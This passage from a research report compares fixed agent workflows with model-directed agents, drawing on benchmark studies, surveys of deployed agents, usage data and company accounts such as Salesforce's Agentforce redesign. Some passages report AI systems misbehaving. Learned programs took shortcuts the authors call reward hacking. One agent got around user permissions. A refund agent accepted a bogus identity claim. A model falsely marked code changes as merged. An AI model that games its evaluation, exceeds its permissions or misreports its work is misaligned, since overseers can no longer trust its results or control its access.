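The calculation above assumes that 47% of issues are even-chance, which is at least reasonable given the variation between runs reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The score of the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. If the issues vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points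 requires as much randomness as 225 even-chance issues out of 500, or 45%. The close match to 47% is partly a coincidence, because these models were different from those in the calculation above.

Luck can't explain the best agent's score, however. Under the same assumptions the standard deviation is about six issues, so a score of 147 would be almost five standard deviations above the average. This shows that one scaffold was better than the others, but not that each scaffold can solve issues the others can't. A second run of the best scaffold might have solved some of the 37 issues that only the other agents solved. A developer also couldn't get all 184 repairs by running all five agents, because only the hidden tests show which of the five patches is right.

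Hao and colleagues address this limit by letting a model redesign the scaffold. In ReCreate, Claude Opus 4.5 reads records of an agent's runs, looks for the causes of failures, and edits the agent's instructions, workflow, tools and memory. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, ReCreate averaged 66.2 across 13 test sets, compared with 60.1 for the best of three human-designed prompting methods. Those were general methods, such as asking the model to criticise and revise its answer, not procedures an expert had written for each task.

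ReCreate improved results least on software repair, where the argument about the ceiling began. On issues from the Django project, its percentages correspond to 127 repairs out of 211, against 124 for the best prompting method. On SymPy they correspond to 35 out of 55, against 34. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a two-point gain on 500 issues takes about nine runs per configuration. The gain on Django is 1.4 points on fewer than half as many issues. ReCreate also depends on a strong model to edit the scaffold. With GPT-5-mini as the editor, it failed to beat the hand-designed methods in most domains.

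### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their systems, he wrote, and this helped at first. In each field, general methods that make use of more computing power, namely search and learning, eventually overtook them. Some developers apply the same reasoning to scaffolds:

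1. Developers write fixed steps to compensate for what current models do badly, such as choosing the next step or noticing that a task is finished.
2. Companies keep improving these abilities by training models with more computing power, including on agent tasks.
3. A written procedure does not improve with the model. It keeps to the cases and methods that its authors had in mind.
4. The benefit of the procedure therefore shrinks while its cost grows, until results improve when developers remove it.
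5. Models improve fast enough that effort spent on procedures is mostly wasted, and developers should work on general tools instead.

The second premise has strong support. With the same 100 lines of code, mini-SWE-agent went from solving about half of SWE-bench Verified to more than four fifths, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from the models. Guo and colleagues expect models to be trained to do more of what scaffolds now do, including checking results and recovering from errors.

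The third premise is only half true, because the order of the steps stays fixed but the model carrying them out improves, as the scores for Agentless show. A better model helps the free agent more, because it improves the agent's choice of steps as well as their execution. In the earlier calculation, the coverage that a fixed workflow needs approaches 100% as the model gets better at picking the next step. This supports the fourth premise in the long run but doesn't show when the crossover comes, and no one has tested the same fixed procedure on several generations of models to find out. Some companies have already removed structure from their agents, while others are still adding it.

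The conclusion also depends on how long a procedure has to last. A workflow that takes a few weeks to write and saves money for a year is worth writing even if the next model makes it obsolete. The argument is stronger against an elaborate scaffold that takes a year to build.

The most important objection is to the first premise. Many steps exist because an organisation requires them, and they would remain even if the model never made a mistake. For example, a shop may require a manager to approve large refunds. A more capable model might judge claims better than the manager, but it still couldn't infer the shop's policy from its own ability or give approval on the manager's behalf.

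One of Hao and colleagues' examples shows that this is also true of small technical rules. An agent repaired a bug in Django, ran the tests successfully and committed the change, as programmers normally do. But the benchmark collected only changes that had been prepared and not yet committed, so it received an empty patch and recorded a failure. Adding a step that inspects the prepared changes before submission raised the pass rate by more than two percentage points. The repair was fine, but the agent needed to know a local convention that it could not have learned by being better at programming.

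A useful test is whether the organisation would still want a step if the model always reached the right answer without it. The shop would still want the eligibility check in the refund procedure, because it needs a record of the check for the auditor, but there would be no reason to keep Agentless's rule that the model must locate the fault before writing a repair. Real procedures mix these two kinds of step, often in the same sentence. In the hospital example, the service must have the caller's consent before it registers an appointment, but it can ask for the date and the department in either order.

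This objection supports keeping the requirement, but not necessarily a fixed workflow. Tools can enforce a rule while the agent chooses its own steps, as in Lim and colleagues' bank experiment. Developers can therefore accept much of Sutton's argument by leaving the method to the model and enforcing only what the organisation requires. Guo and colleagues expect a similar division. They expect training to take over other functions of the scaffold, while permissions, audit logs and human approval of high-impact changes stay outside the model.

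Sutton criticized building human knowledge into systems by hand. His criticism doesn't rule out fixed workflows produced by search or learning, the methods he recommended, and researchers have used both to produce them.

### Workflows found by search

AFlow (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for a workflow automatically. Two of its researchers, Hong and Zhuge, had earlier written MetaGPT's procedures by hand. AFlow represents a workflow as a graph in which each node is a call to a model and the connections carry data from one call to the next. Its search can combine common building blocks from an included library.

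AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search and keeps a tree of all the workflow versions tried so far. In each round, the algorithm picks a version, favouring those with high scores but sometimes trying others. A model proposes a change, such as adding a step that reviews the answer. The software then runs the new version on problems with known answers and stores its score in the tree. When the search ends, the developer keeps the best version and uses it for every new problem, so the workflow is then as fixed as one that a person wrote.

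*CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared AFlow with other methods on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, using GPT-4o-mini. AFlow's workflows averaged 78.8%, compared with 76.6% for the best hand-designed team of agents and 73.2% for plain prompting. Automation does not guarantee improvement, since ADAS, an earlier system in which a model rewrites an agent's code, averaged 70.4%, less than plain prompting.

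Sun and colleagues object that even the best single workflow is too rigid, because it does too much work on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Writing a new workflow for each problem would be flexible but expensive. Their system, published in October 2026, instead builds a pool of workflows and learns which one to use. A model writes a workflow for each of a sample of training problems and revises it after failures. The system then trains a predictor to estimate how well a given workflow will do on a given problem. During training it chooses the workflow with the highest value of

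*f*(*x*) + *α*·*u*(*x*)

where *x* represents the problem and the workflow together, *f* is the predicted score, *u* measures how unfamiliar the combination is, and *α* sets how much the system favours unfamiliar ones. The second term stops it from settling too early on a workflow that happened to do well. On new problems it drops this term and uses the workflow with the best prediction.

This raised the average to 81.4%, 2.6 points above AFlow. The result supports the claim that using one procedure for all cases is a limit, but the gain is modest and was measured on short problems with a weak model from 2024. The system also keeps most of the fixed structure, because it chooses between workflows whose steps don't change.

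*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, also from October 2026, trains the models that write and run the workflows. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, a single agent with tools scored 20.7% on a collection of difficult tasks. Workflows that the same model wrote for each task scored 32.1%. Training two or more of the agents together, the most successful method, raised this to 37.1%. According to the paper, teams of agents often gain little or nothing over a strong single agent on the usual datasets. The paper's own tasks each combine several questions, which probably makes them unusually easy to divide between agents.

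### Workflows learned from examples

Kumar and colleagues, whose hand-built workflows had done better than a ReAct agent, also tried to learn workflows from examples. In code distillation, one of their two methods, a model writes several candidate programs from records of successful runs and descriptions of the available tools. The software runs each candidate on training cases and sends the failures of the best one back to the model for another round. The program can return no answer, and an ordinary model call then handles the case.

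In the second method, Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as a supervisor that repeatedly revises a workflow. It reads the current code, a sample of failed cases, the number and cost of calls to each tool, and the outcome of its earlier changes. The system keeps a revision if accuracy on the training cases rises, or if training accuracy stays level and accuracy on a separate evaluation set rises. The supervisor can start from the hand-built workflow or from the tools alone.

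On eight tasks, the hand-built workflows averaged 0.55, and code distillation with the hand-built tools averaged 0.67. The best variant averaged 0.76. In that variant, the supervisor started from tools alone, using a set that a model had extracted from earlier runs.

The best variant's lead over the hand-built workflow is partly an artefact of how the two were evaluated. Kumar and colleagues picked the supervisor's workflow that scored highest on the evaluation set and reported its score on that same set, but they scored the hand-built workflow on separate test cases. In another experiment in the paper, three of the configurations that did best on validation cases scored more than ten percentage points lower on new ones.

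The learned programs sometimes stopped using a language model and the tools altogether on three tasks: planning a trip, scheduling meetings, and checking whether basketball teams' proposed deals break league rules. These programs, some hundreds of steps long, picked facts out of the text with fixed patterns and then searched for a solution. One solved 97% of the trip-planning cases, compared with 21% for the hand-built workflow.

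The table shows the averages with and without the tasks that each method solved by code alone.

| Workflow | Average on eight tasks | Average without tasks solved by code alone | Hand-built workflow on those remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code distillation, hand-built tools | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Supervisor, learned tools | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Code distillation's whole advantage therefore comes from two tasks where it eliminated the model, and it did slightly worse than people on the other six. The supervisor still leads by 0.05, though the choice of evaluation cases could have inflated that lead. Kumar and colleagues note that their overall conclusions also hold for three reasoning puzzles on which the programs didn't take such shortcuts, but code distillation's average gain on those puzzles is only about 0.02.

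On trip planning, the hand-built workflow seems to have been the limit. In a separate set of runs, the supervisor stayed at 50% on the evaluation set when it started from the person's workflow, but reached 100% when it started from the tools alone. The person had divided the task into steps for a language model, and the better solution was an ordinary search program. On meeting schedules, starting from the person's workflow gave the better result, 100% compared with 83% from the tools alone.

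Kumar and colleagues call the shortcuts "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The term is a little harsh, since most of the programs worked on new cases. For a travel company whose requests always arrive in the same format, a cheap program that is right 97% of the time is a better product. It would be much less useful to a company whose customers write in their own words, because the fixed patterns would miss most of what they said.

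### Writing the program once

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aim to remove the model from the workflow when it runs. A model writes the workflow's program once, and the program then handles every case. A person first describes the workflow in a structured text file. The system selects tested templates for routine matters such as database access, and the model fills in the business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines. The system then checks the program for security flaws, checks its syntax, runs it in isolation, and compares its results with known answers. If any of these four checks fails, the model gets the error and writes a new version.

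On 400 tasks that required choosing a function and its inputs from a written request, 384 programs passed all the checks, and they ran without any model calls. Writing a program took about 9,600 tokens. Calling Claude Opus 4.5 directly took 552 tokens per request, so a program pays for itself after

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17

requests. A program also ran in 4.5 milliseconds instead of two seconds, and gave the same output every time for the same input.

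These savings assume that one program can serve many different requests. The paper reports 400 attempts to write a program for 400 tasks, which suggests that each program had to handle only the request it came from. Any ordinary program should give the same result on an identical input, so perfect repeatability doesn't show what happens when the next customer words the request differently.

In a test on 5,680 scanned invoices, a program that relied on text patterns alone read 20.3% of the key fields correctly, while Claude Opus 4.5, called directly, read 80.0%. Suppliers lay out their invoices in too many ways for fixed patterns to cover. Trooskens and colleagues therefore let the program call the model to read individual fields, with the prompt and answer format fixed in advance. This version also reached 80.0% on key fields, and it scored 80.4% on the individual items listed in the invoices,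 against 74.5% for the direct call. It took less than half as long as the direct call in a typical case, although retries made about a tenth of the cases very slow.

Trooskens and colleagues recommend programs that never call a model only for fully structured work, programs that call a model for mixed work, and agents when the steps themselves are unknown. The lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, which hosts the project's code. The approach can benefit from a better model with little effort, because a developer can have the new model rewrite the program. But a person still has to describe the workflow correctly, which Trooskens and colleagues list among their main limitations. If the description leaves out a kind of case, the program will too, whichever model writes it.

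### Auditing a program that a model wrote

A program is in some ways easier to audit than an agent, because it can't change until somebody replaces it. An agent may take different steps on every run, so a reviewer has to keep examining records. Kumar and colleagues' supervisor saves every version of the code with the reason it gave for each change.

A learned refund program could go wrong in the same way as the programs that bypassed their tools. If every customer who attached a photograph in the training cases was entitled to a refund, the program could learn to pay on the basis of the photograph and never look up the order. An agent might skip that check on some runs, but this program would skip it every time. An accuracy test would not detect the problem if the new cases followed the same pattern, but a measure such as grounded success would, because the program made none of the expected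 tool calls.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such programs defeat the purpose of an interpretable workflow, and they leave auditing learned workflows to future research. Auditors can read the code, but this can be slow. The code in Trooskens and colleagues' tests averaged 23.8 on a standard measure that counts the separate paths through a program, about three times their figure for code written by people.

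The paper's own example shows why someone should still read the program. An insurer wants to automate decisions about whether to cover a weight-loss and diabetes drug. The model extracts a few facts from the patient's chart. Code then approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body mass index of at least 30 and has already tried other treatments without success. The written description requires a check that the body mass index is between 10 and 100, presumably to catch misread charts. The printed program lacks this check and instead tests the patient's blood sugar value, which plays no part in the decision. The missing check may be in the extraction function, which the paper doesn't print. If it isn't, the program would accept an index of 31.0 misread as 310. It would also accept 21 misread as 210, which could wrongly make the patient eligible.

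A developer can rely less on careful reading by building the requirement into the tools. If the payment tool won't run without a recorded order check, a learned program can't pay on the basis of a photograph alone. The developer can also reject any candidate program that doesn't call the required tools on test cases. Both safeguards matter more if the system regularly rewrites its programs, because every new version would need its own review. Trooskens and colleagues envisage using results from live operation to decide which parts of the code to regenerate.

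## What interviews and surveys say about deployed agents

Companies rarely publish which designs they choose for agents that people use at work, and the experiments so far only compare designs on test tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to find out what companies choose. The team, drawn from three American universities, IBM Research and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, interviewed the developers of 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They collected the data between April and November 2025, released a first version of the study in December, and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

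Most of the teams interviewed for the study had fixed the order of their agents' steps. The study helps explain why teams do this, but it can't show that the fixed order made the agents reliable.

### Who took part

For the interviews, the researchers started with teams they knew at large technology companies. They then looked for teams in other industries and regions and at companies of other sizes, guided by what they had already found. Fifteen of the 20 cases still came from late-stage or mature organisations. Fourteen of the agents were in full production, and six were in final pilots.

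Two to five researchers, none affiliated with the organisation, interviewed each team for 30 to 90 minutes. At least three researchers then independently labelled the themes in each set of notes. They settled disagreements by discussion and grouped the labels into broader categories.

The survey had 47 questions, all optional. The researchers circulated it at two events for agent developers, through an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, and on social media. Only 111 of the 306 respondents said what stage their system had reached, and 86 of those had a system in production or in a pilot. The main results cover those 86, but many of them skipped questions, so most percentages are based on 27 to 69 answers.

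Pan and colleagues list several biases. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, company policy determined who could talk, and survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks. The field also changed during data collection. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how teams approach the work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

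About 61% of survey respondents with deployed agents used an outside framework such as LangGraph, compared with three of the 20 interviewed teams. Because the two samples differ this much, figures from the interviews may be a poor guide to deployed agents in general.

### A fixed sequence with freedom inside the steps

In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a predefined workflow. One of these agents prepares and obtains insurance approvals, a job that otherwise takes up clinicians' time. Its developers fixed the sequence of steps, but the model has some freedom in how it carries out each one. This resembles the version of the refund system that has a fixed order and an agent loop inside the eligibility check.

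Developers of agents for insurance work have good reason to be cautious. Pan and colleagues note that the only clear signals of an error in this work are its consequences, such as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. These signals arrive slowly and are hard to turn into an automatic test.

Only one team let its agent explore without constraints. That agent moves code to newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, so a mistake there does little harm. Tests can catch mistakes, and the agent's changes reach the live code only after software has verified them.

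Many teams also restricted what the agent could do. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three used sandboxes or simulations. Another team wrote a layer of functions between the agent and the production tools. One gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but found the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Like the rule that Lim and colleagues attached to their bank's tools, these restrictions apply whether the workflow or the agent determines the next step. They also make it hard to know how much of an agent's reliability comes from its workflow.

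### Counting steps

The survey's best-known result, based on 60 answers, is that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

| Steps the agent can take before it needs user input | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 28 | 47% |
| Five to ten | 13 | 22% |
| Tens | 10 | 17% |
| Hundreds or more | 5 | 8% |
| No limit | 4 | 7% |

Even if these 60 systems were a random sample, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points either way.

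The survey question was how many "steps or cycles" can run until the agent requires user input, but Pan and colleagues present this figure as evidence that teams use static workflows. A refund program with four fixed steps belongs in the first row, and so does a model-directed agent that has to consult the customer after every third tool call. A fixed workflow that takes an application through 30 steps unattended belongs in the third row. Only the interviews show who set the order of the steps.

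The researchers also looked at a larger set of 89 answers, which included prototypes, research systems and retired systems. Agents in this set could run for longer. They conclude that teams deliberately limit autonomy when they put an agent into production. That is plausible, but some of the prototypes may have been newer and more ambitious, and may later have gone into production with the same autonomy. The researchers asked about each system only once, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

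### Why teams limit their agents

The interviewed developers said they limited the number of steps to keep their agents reliable and to control time and cost. The main factors they named were the complexity of the problem, the model's tendency to plan differently from one run to the next, and latency (the time a user has to wait).

Agents are hard to test because the same request can lead to different behaviour. Three teams struggled for this reason when they tried to add their agents to the automated tests they already used for other software. A fixed sequence of steps removes one source of this variation, but the model's output at each step can still vary.

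Latency can't be a strong reason for most teams to use fixed workflows. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work in the background, and 66% of the 53 survey respondents who answered the question could accept response times of minutes or longer. Latency matters much more for voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation.

Frequent stops also let an expert check the work before it takes effect. One agent investigates faults in computer systems and suggests a repair, but an engineer decides whether to carry it out. If the agent ran longer unattended, the engineer would have more to review and might find a mistake too late.

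According to the paper's abstract, 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". The figure comes from a survey question that let respondents select every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. Human evaluation was selected by 23 of the 31 respondents, but this doesn't show that they relied on it most, so "primarily" is too strong. Sixteen of the 31 also used models to evaluate the output.

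In the interviews, teams described how they combine model scoring with human review. A model scores each final answer, and the system accepts those that score above a set threshold and sends the rest to a human expert. Experts also check a sample of the accepted answers, for example 5%, in case the model gave a wrong answer a high score.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own, and building one is slow. One team spent months writing about 40 test scenarios, then another six months expanding the set to about 100. Without a benchmark, a team can't easily find out whether an agent with more freedom would do better, which may be another reason to keep a workflow that already works.

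A workflow can also tie a team to an old model. One company's agent, which helps with software development from start to finish, had prompts, a scaffold and tests that had come to depend on how a particular model behaved. Newer models could break the workflow, so the team had to keep the old model running alongside the new one. This supports Nandi and colleagues' advice to retest an agent before changing its model, but it is also a drawback of the scaffold, since the newer model may have been capable of the work in a scaffold built for it.

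### Whether the workflow made the agents reliable

The developers may well be right about what their agents need, since they have seen those agents fail. But the study didn't compare fixed and model-directed versions of the same agent, and it interviewed only teams whose agents had reached users.

Suppose 100 companies start agent projects, 80 with a fixed workflow and 20 with model-directed agents. If half of each group succeeds, 40 of the 50 successful projects will have a fixed workflow. A researcher who interviews only the successful teams will find that 80% use a fixed workflow, even though the choice made no difference to success. To learn whether fixed workflows helped, the researcher would also need to know how many of the failed projects used one.

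Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) come closer to studying failure in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*. They interviewed executives and project leaders about 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations, and asked what had gone wrong beforehand. In 61% of cases, the organisation had already had an AI project fail. Interviewees blamed broken business processes, a lack of involvement from the business side, and the assumption that a model would fix work that needed redesigning. These accounts don't show how much freedom the failed systems gave the model, so we can't tell whether structure would have prevented the failures.

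The same study found that more human review doesn't necessarily go with better results. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed only exceptions or a sample, compared with 30% where a person approved every output. Pereira and colleagues warn that this partly reflects the choice of tasks, because companies tend to use lighter review for high-volume work where mistakes are recoverable. Their own breakdown supports this. Field service, where people typically approved every output, gained 80% on average, while claims processing, where they typically reviewed only exceptions, gained 50%. A hospital couldn't expect to double its gains just by ending doctors' checks of their notes, and the law may require those checks anyway.

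Only 20% of the 51 deployments were agentic. Pan and colleagues studied only systems whose developers considered them agents, so they could not determine how many companies chose something simpler.

### How much autonomy people gave agents in 2026

No later study seems to have put Pan and colleagues' questions to a comparable group of companies. The best independent check comes from usage data, which don't depend on what developers remember or choose to say. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API, along with sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent.

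About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Pan and colleagues' similar figure of 74% measures something different, the share of developers who use human evaluation. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every action becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

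These figures are estimates. Claude classified the calls, and the researchers couldn't see safeguards or human reviews elsewhere in a customer's system. They also couldn't link separate calls into complete runs, so the data don't show whether a program or the model chose the order of the calls.

The data from Claude Code covers complete sessions. Half of its turns, the periods in which it works before stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

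Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

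Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among other evidence, it cites a smooth rise in the length of the longest turns, with no jumps when new models came out. This is weak evidence that the models had unused ability, because the rise would also be smooth if users switched to new models gradually. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits when people use it more.

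Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude Code is a model-directed agent, yet it typically worked in short runs under close human direction, so short runs don't show that an agent is following a fixed workflow. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which probably includes many of the longest unattended runs.

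A more recent study of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), also found that many don't approve each step. In its survey, where respondents could evidently give more than one answer, 52.3% checked the result after the agent had finished, 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. About 70% paid closer attention when the work was important or risky, and a quarter said that their attention was limited or had declined.

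People were thus still commonly involved in 2026, but they increasingly stepped in during or after a run instead of before each action. Most of this evidence concerns programming, where tests can catch many errors and developers can undo a change. It is weak evidence of whether an insurer would give its agent the same freedom.

### Workflows that people share

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public templates that use language models in n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Only 23% were simple chains. Most of the others had branches, loops or several separate parts. The most common arrangement, found in 27% of the places where a model appeared, was ordinary program logic both before and after the model. In a support workflow, for example, a rule might select certain messages, a model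 might judge their tone, and another rule might send them to the right team.

A step in a fixed workflow can also contain an agent. The model could call tools in at least 19% of the model configurations that Tang and colleagues counted.

The study's templates suggest that a fixed workflow may include little protection. Only 1,829 of the 6,003 templates had any of the platform's error handling, such as retrying a failed step, and the researchers could trace that error handling to a model's output in only 684. Human approval steps were also relatively uncommon. The templates are examples for others to adapt, and nobody knows how many run in a real business. The study also doesn't show that fixed workflows are more popular than model-directed agents, because n8n is a tool for building workflows.

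## Company reports on reliability and human oversight

Some companies have publicly explained why they gave an agent fixed steps or removed them. The writers watched their agents fail, so their accounts are good evidence of what can go wrong, but weaker evidence of how often, since the companies rarely publish error rates from before and after a change. Most of these companies also sell an agent platform or a model.

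### False "merged" marks at Imprint

Will Larson built an agent for the staff of his company, Imprint, and describes it in *Building an internal agent*. Programmers at Imprint post proposed code changes in a Slack channel for colleagues to review. People often merged a change into the main code without marking the message as done, so anyone looking for changes to review had to check requests that were already finished.

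Larson gave the job to a model with a four-step prompt, which told it to read the last ten messages, pick out those with exactly one link to a code change, look up each change on GitHub, and add a "merged" mark if the status was merged or closed. This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that nobody had merged. Colleagues skip marked changes, so a false mark can leave a change unreviewed, which is worse than the few seconds a reviewer loses when a mark is missing. Larson concluded that the agent had not solved the problem, since people couldn't rely on the marks.

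He then added a setting that lets either the model or a Python script run a workflow. By default, the model picks the tools. In the other mode, the script calls the same tools in an order that a programmer wrote, and it can still call a model for a step that needs one. Engineers review these scripts like any other code. The change made the workflow more predictable, but the script has the same permissions as the model had.

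Every new workflow at Imprint still starts with the model controlling it, so Larson's team sees how the task goes in practice before setting the procedure in code. The team rewrites a workflow as a script only if it proves unreliable or slow, and Claude Code can almost always convert the prompt on the first attempt. Larson expects to keep some workflows in code even as models improve, because ordinary software solves some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly.

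His example is unusually well suited to code because GitHub stores the status of every change, so the task needs no judgement. It is a poor guide to work that does need judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's letter describes damage.

### Fixed and free steps in Agentforce

The business software company Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform that other companies use to build agents. In its earlier version, a model made every decision during the conversation. Salesforce's architects write that identical requests could take different routes, so a workflow that passed its tests could behave differently with customers. The agent also kept no record of which mandatory steps a customer had completed, and it sometimes returned to a finished one. A simple exchange needed at least three model calls, and a task with several steps needed at least five.

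Phil Mui, who leads software engineering for Agentforce, describes a failure in an early refund agent in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (2026). During a test, an engineer offered the agent "my very valid and very verified email", and it accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay. In the new design, a verification function must report success before the run can move on to the refund, and the model cannot influence the result.

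The new version has been generally available since February 2026. Developers write the agent's behaviour in a language called Agent Script, which combines logic instructions that run as code and prompt instructions that the model interprets during the conversation, all in one file. Salesforce advises developers to write a decision as logic whenever they can express it in code, and to leave the parts that need judgement or natural conversation to the model.

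In the architects' main example, a bank customer asks to send $800 from an account that holds $600, and the bank's limit is $1,000 per transfer. The script confirms that it has both account numbers and a positive amount, compares the amount with the limit, and fetches the balance. It finds a shortfall of $200, so a variable called validation_passed stays false. While that variable is false, the platform leaves the transfer tool out of the list of tools the model receives. The model explains the problem and suggests sending $600. If the customer agrees and the new amount passes every check, the script sets the variable to true and the transfer tool appears. The tool takes its inputs from stored values, so the model can't change the amount after the checks.

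This is close to the rule that Lim and colleagues attached to their simulated bank's tools, and it should resist persuasion for the same reason. It also has the same limitations. The checks would accept a valid account number that belongs to the wrong person. When an amount exceeds the transfer limit, the example script offers to split it into several transfers. If the bank set that limit to slow down fraud, the agent would be telling the customer how to get around it, even though the code enforced it on each transfer.

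A script can also cause the repeated and skipped steps it was meant to prevent. The platform doesn't withdraw a tool after the model has used it, so the model can make a second transfer if validation_passed stays true after the first. One block of code runs before the model does, and runs again after every tool call and every new message, so a payment placed there could go out twice. Another block runs after the model, but the platform skips it if the developer has set an action's output to go straight to the user. Salesforce documents all three problems and how to avoid them, but the developer has to know about them.

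The model usually still decides which part of the agent handles a request. Mui recommends small models trained to make this choice, which often takes them about 50 milliseconds. If one of them sends a complaint to the wrong part, the agent may follow every step of the wrong procedure.

### Why Salesforce changed course

In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, which summarises that report, the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar said that everyone at the company had been more confident in the models a year earlier. She blamed the drop in confidence on the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. A Salesforce spokesperson denied that the company was retreating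 from language models.

Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, gave the company's reply to Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, an article on a news site for Salesforce users. Thattai said the aim was more control, and that models become less consistent as a process gets more complex. In finance or healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay". In both versions, models did not follow long procedures reliably enough, so the two differ mainly in tone.

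The redesign began before the news report. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, published in October 2025, Mui presented the graph as a way to give agents a company's standard operating procedures. He described a home builder's agent that helped people fill in an enquiry form but could lose track of the form if someone asked about the weather in Austin. The graph keeps the current position outside the conversation, so the agent can answer and then return to the right question.

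Salesforce has published no measurement of how much the redesign helped. Mui reports "significant improvements" in resolved cases and customer satisfaction on Salesforce's own help site, but gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of replacing the old help pages. The company's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) reports more than 18,500 customer organisations, which measures sales. Morgan notes that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had earlier claimed about 93% accuracy for its agents, but it is unclear what that figure counts. It could mean that about 7% of whole conversations go wrong, but if it refers to single steps and errors are independent, a five-step procedure would be right only about 70% of the time.

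A second Salesforce project shows that a fixed order of steps may not be what makes an agent reliable. According to FORSMILE's *SalesforceのインフラAIエージェント* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, Salesforce's engineers wanted an agent to reduce the unused processor capacity reserved by thousands of its services. They first kept adding exceptions to the prompt, but the agent remained unreliable on complicated code. They then divided the work among agents for research, planning, writing the change and checking it. The same inputs still produced different plans between runs, even after the engineers upgraded the model and added a reviewing agent.

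Dividing the work into stages did not make the system reliable enough while a model did the optimisation. In the version the engineers kept, a solver does it instead. A solver is a conventional program that returns the same answer for the same input. Models still read the configuration files and write the proposed change, which counts as a success if it passes automated builds and tests. The engineers reported better reliability but gave no figures for it, and the millions of dollars they mention are potential savings.

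*Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Salesforce released a back-office agent that it advertises for its fixed execution and its record of every action. At the same time, Salesforce began piloting Hunter, a sales agent that turns a request into a goal, makes its own plan and works on it for weeks. Hunter also decides when to ask the salesperson for approval, but Salesforce didn't explain in its announcement how a customer would set the threshold for asking.

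### Teams that removed structure

Lance Martin (2025) describes the opposite experience in his essay "Learning the Bitter Lesson". In late 2024 he released a program that researched a topic on the web and wrote a report. One model call divided the request into sections, several others researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and the program joined the results. He avoided tool calling because the models did it unreliably.

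Within months, models had become much better at calling tools, but Martin's program couldn't use that ability. It also divided every request into sections, even when this didn't suit the question, and the sections often didn't fit together. He first let the agents plan the research and use tools, but each still wrote its own section, so the reports remained disjointed. He then moved all the writing to a single step at the end. The new version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a test of research agents, which put it in the top ten.

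Martin gives no score for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. His last change removed the rule about how to divide the work but introduced another fixed arrangement, because the system now always finishes its research before it writes. He advises developers to write down which weaknesses of the model their design assumes, to check those assumptions as models improve, and to make the structure easy to remove.

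Anthropic followed similar advice in a system, described in March 2026, that builds whole applications from a short request. An earlier version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too soon when it estimated that it was running out of context. The engineers cleared the context at intervals and gave a fresh agent a written handover. This problem largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so they dropped the resets. Anthropic calls the resets "dead weight" in *Scaling Managed Agents*, which Martin co-wrote after joining the company.

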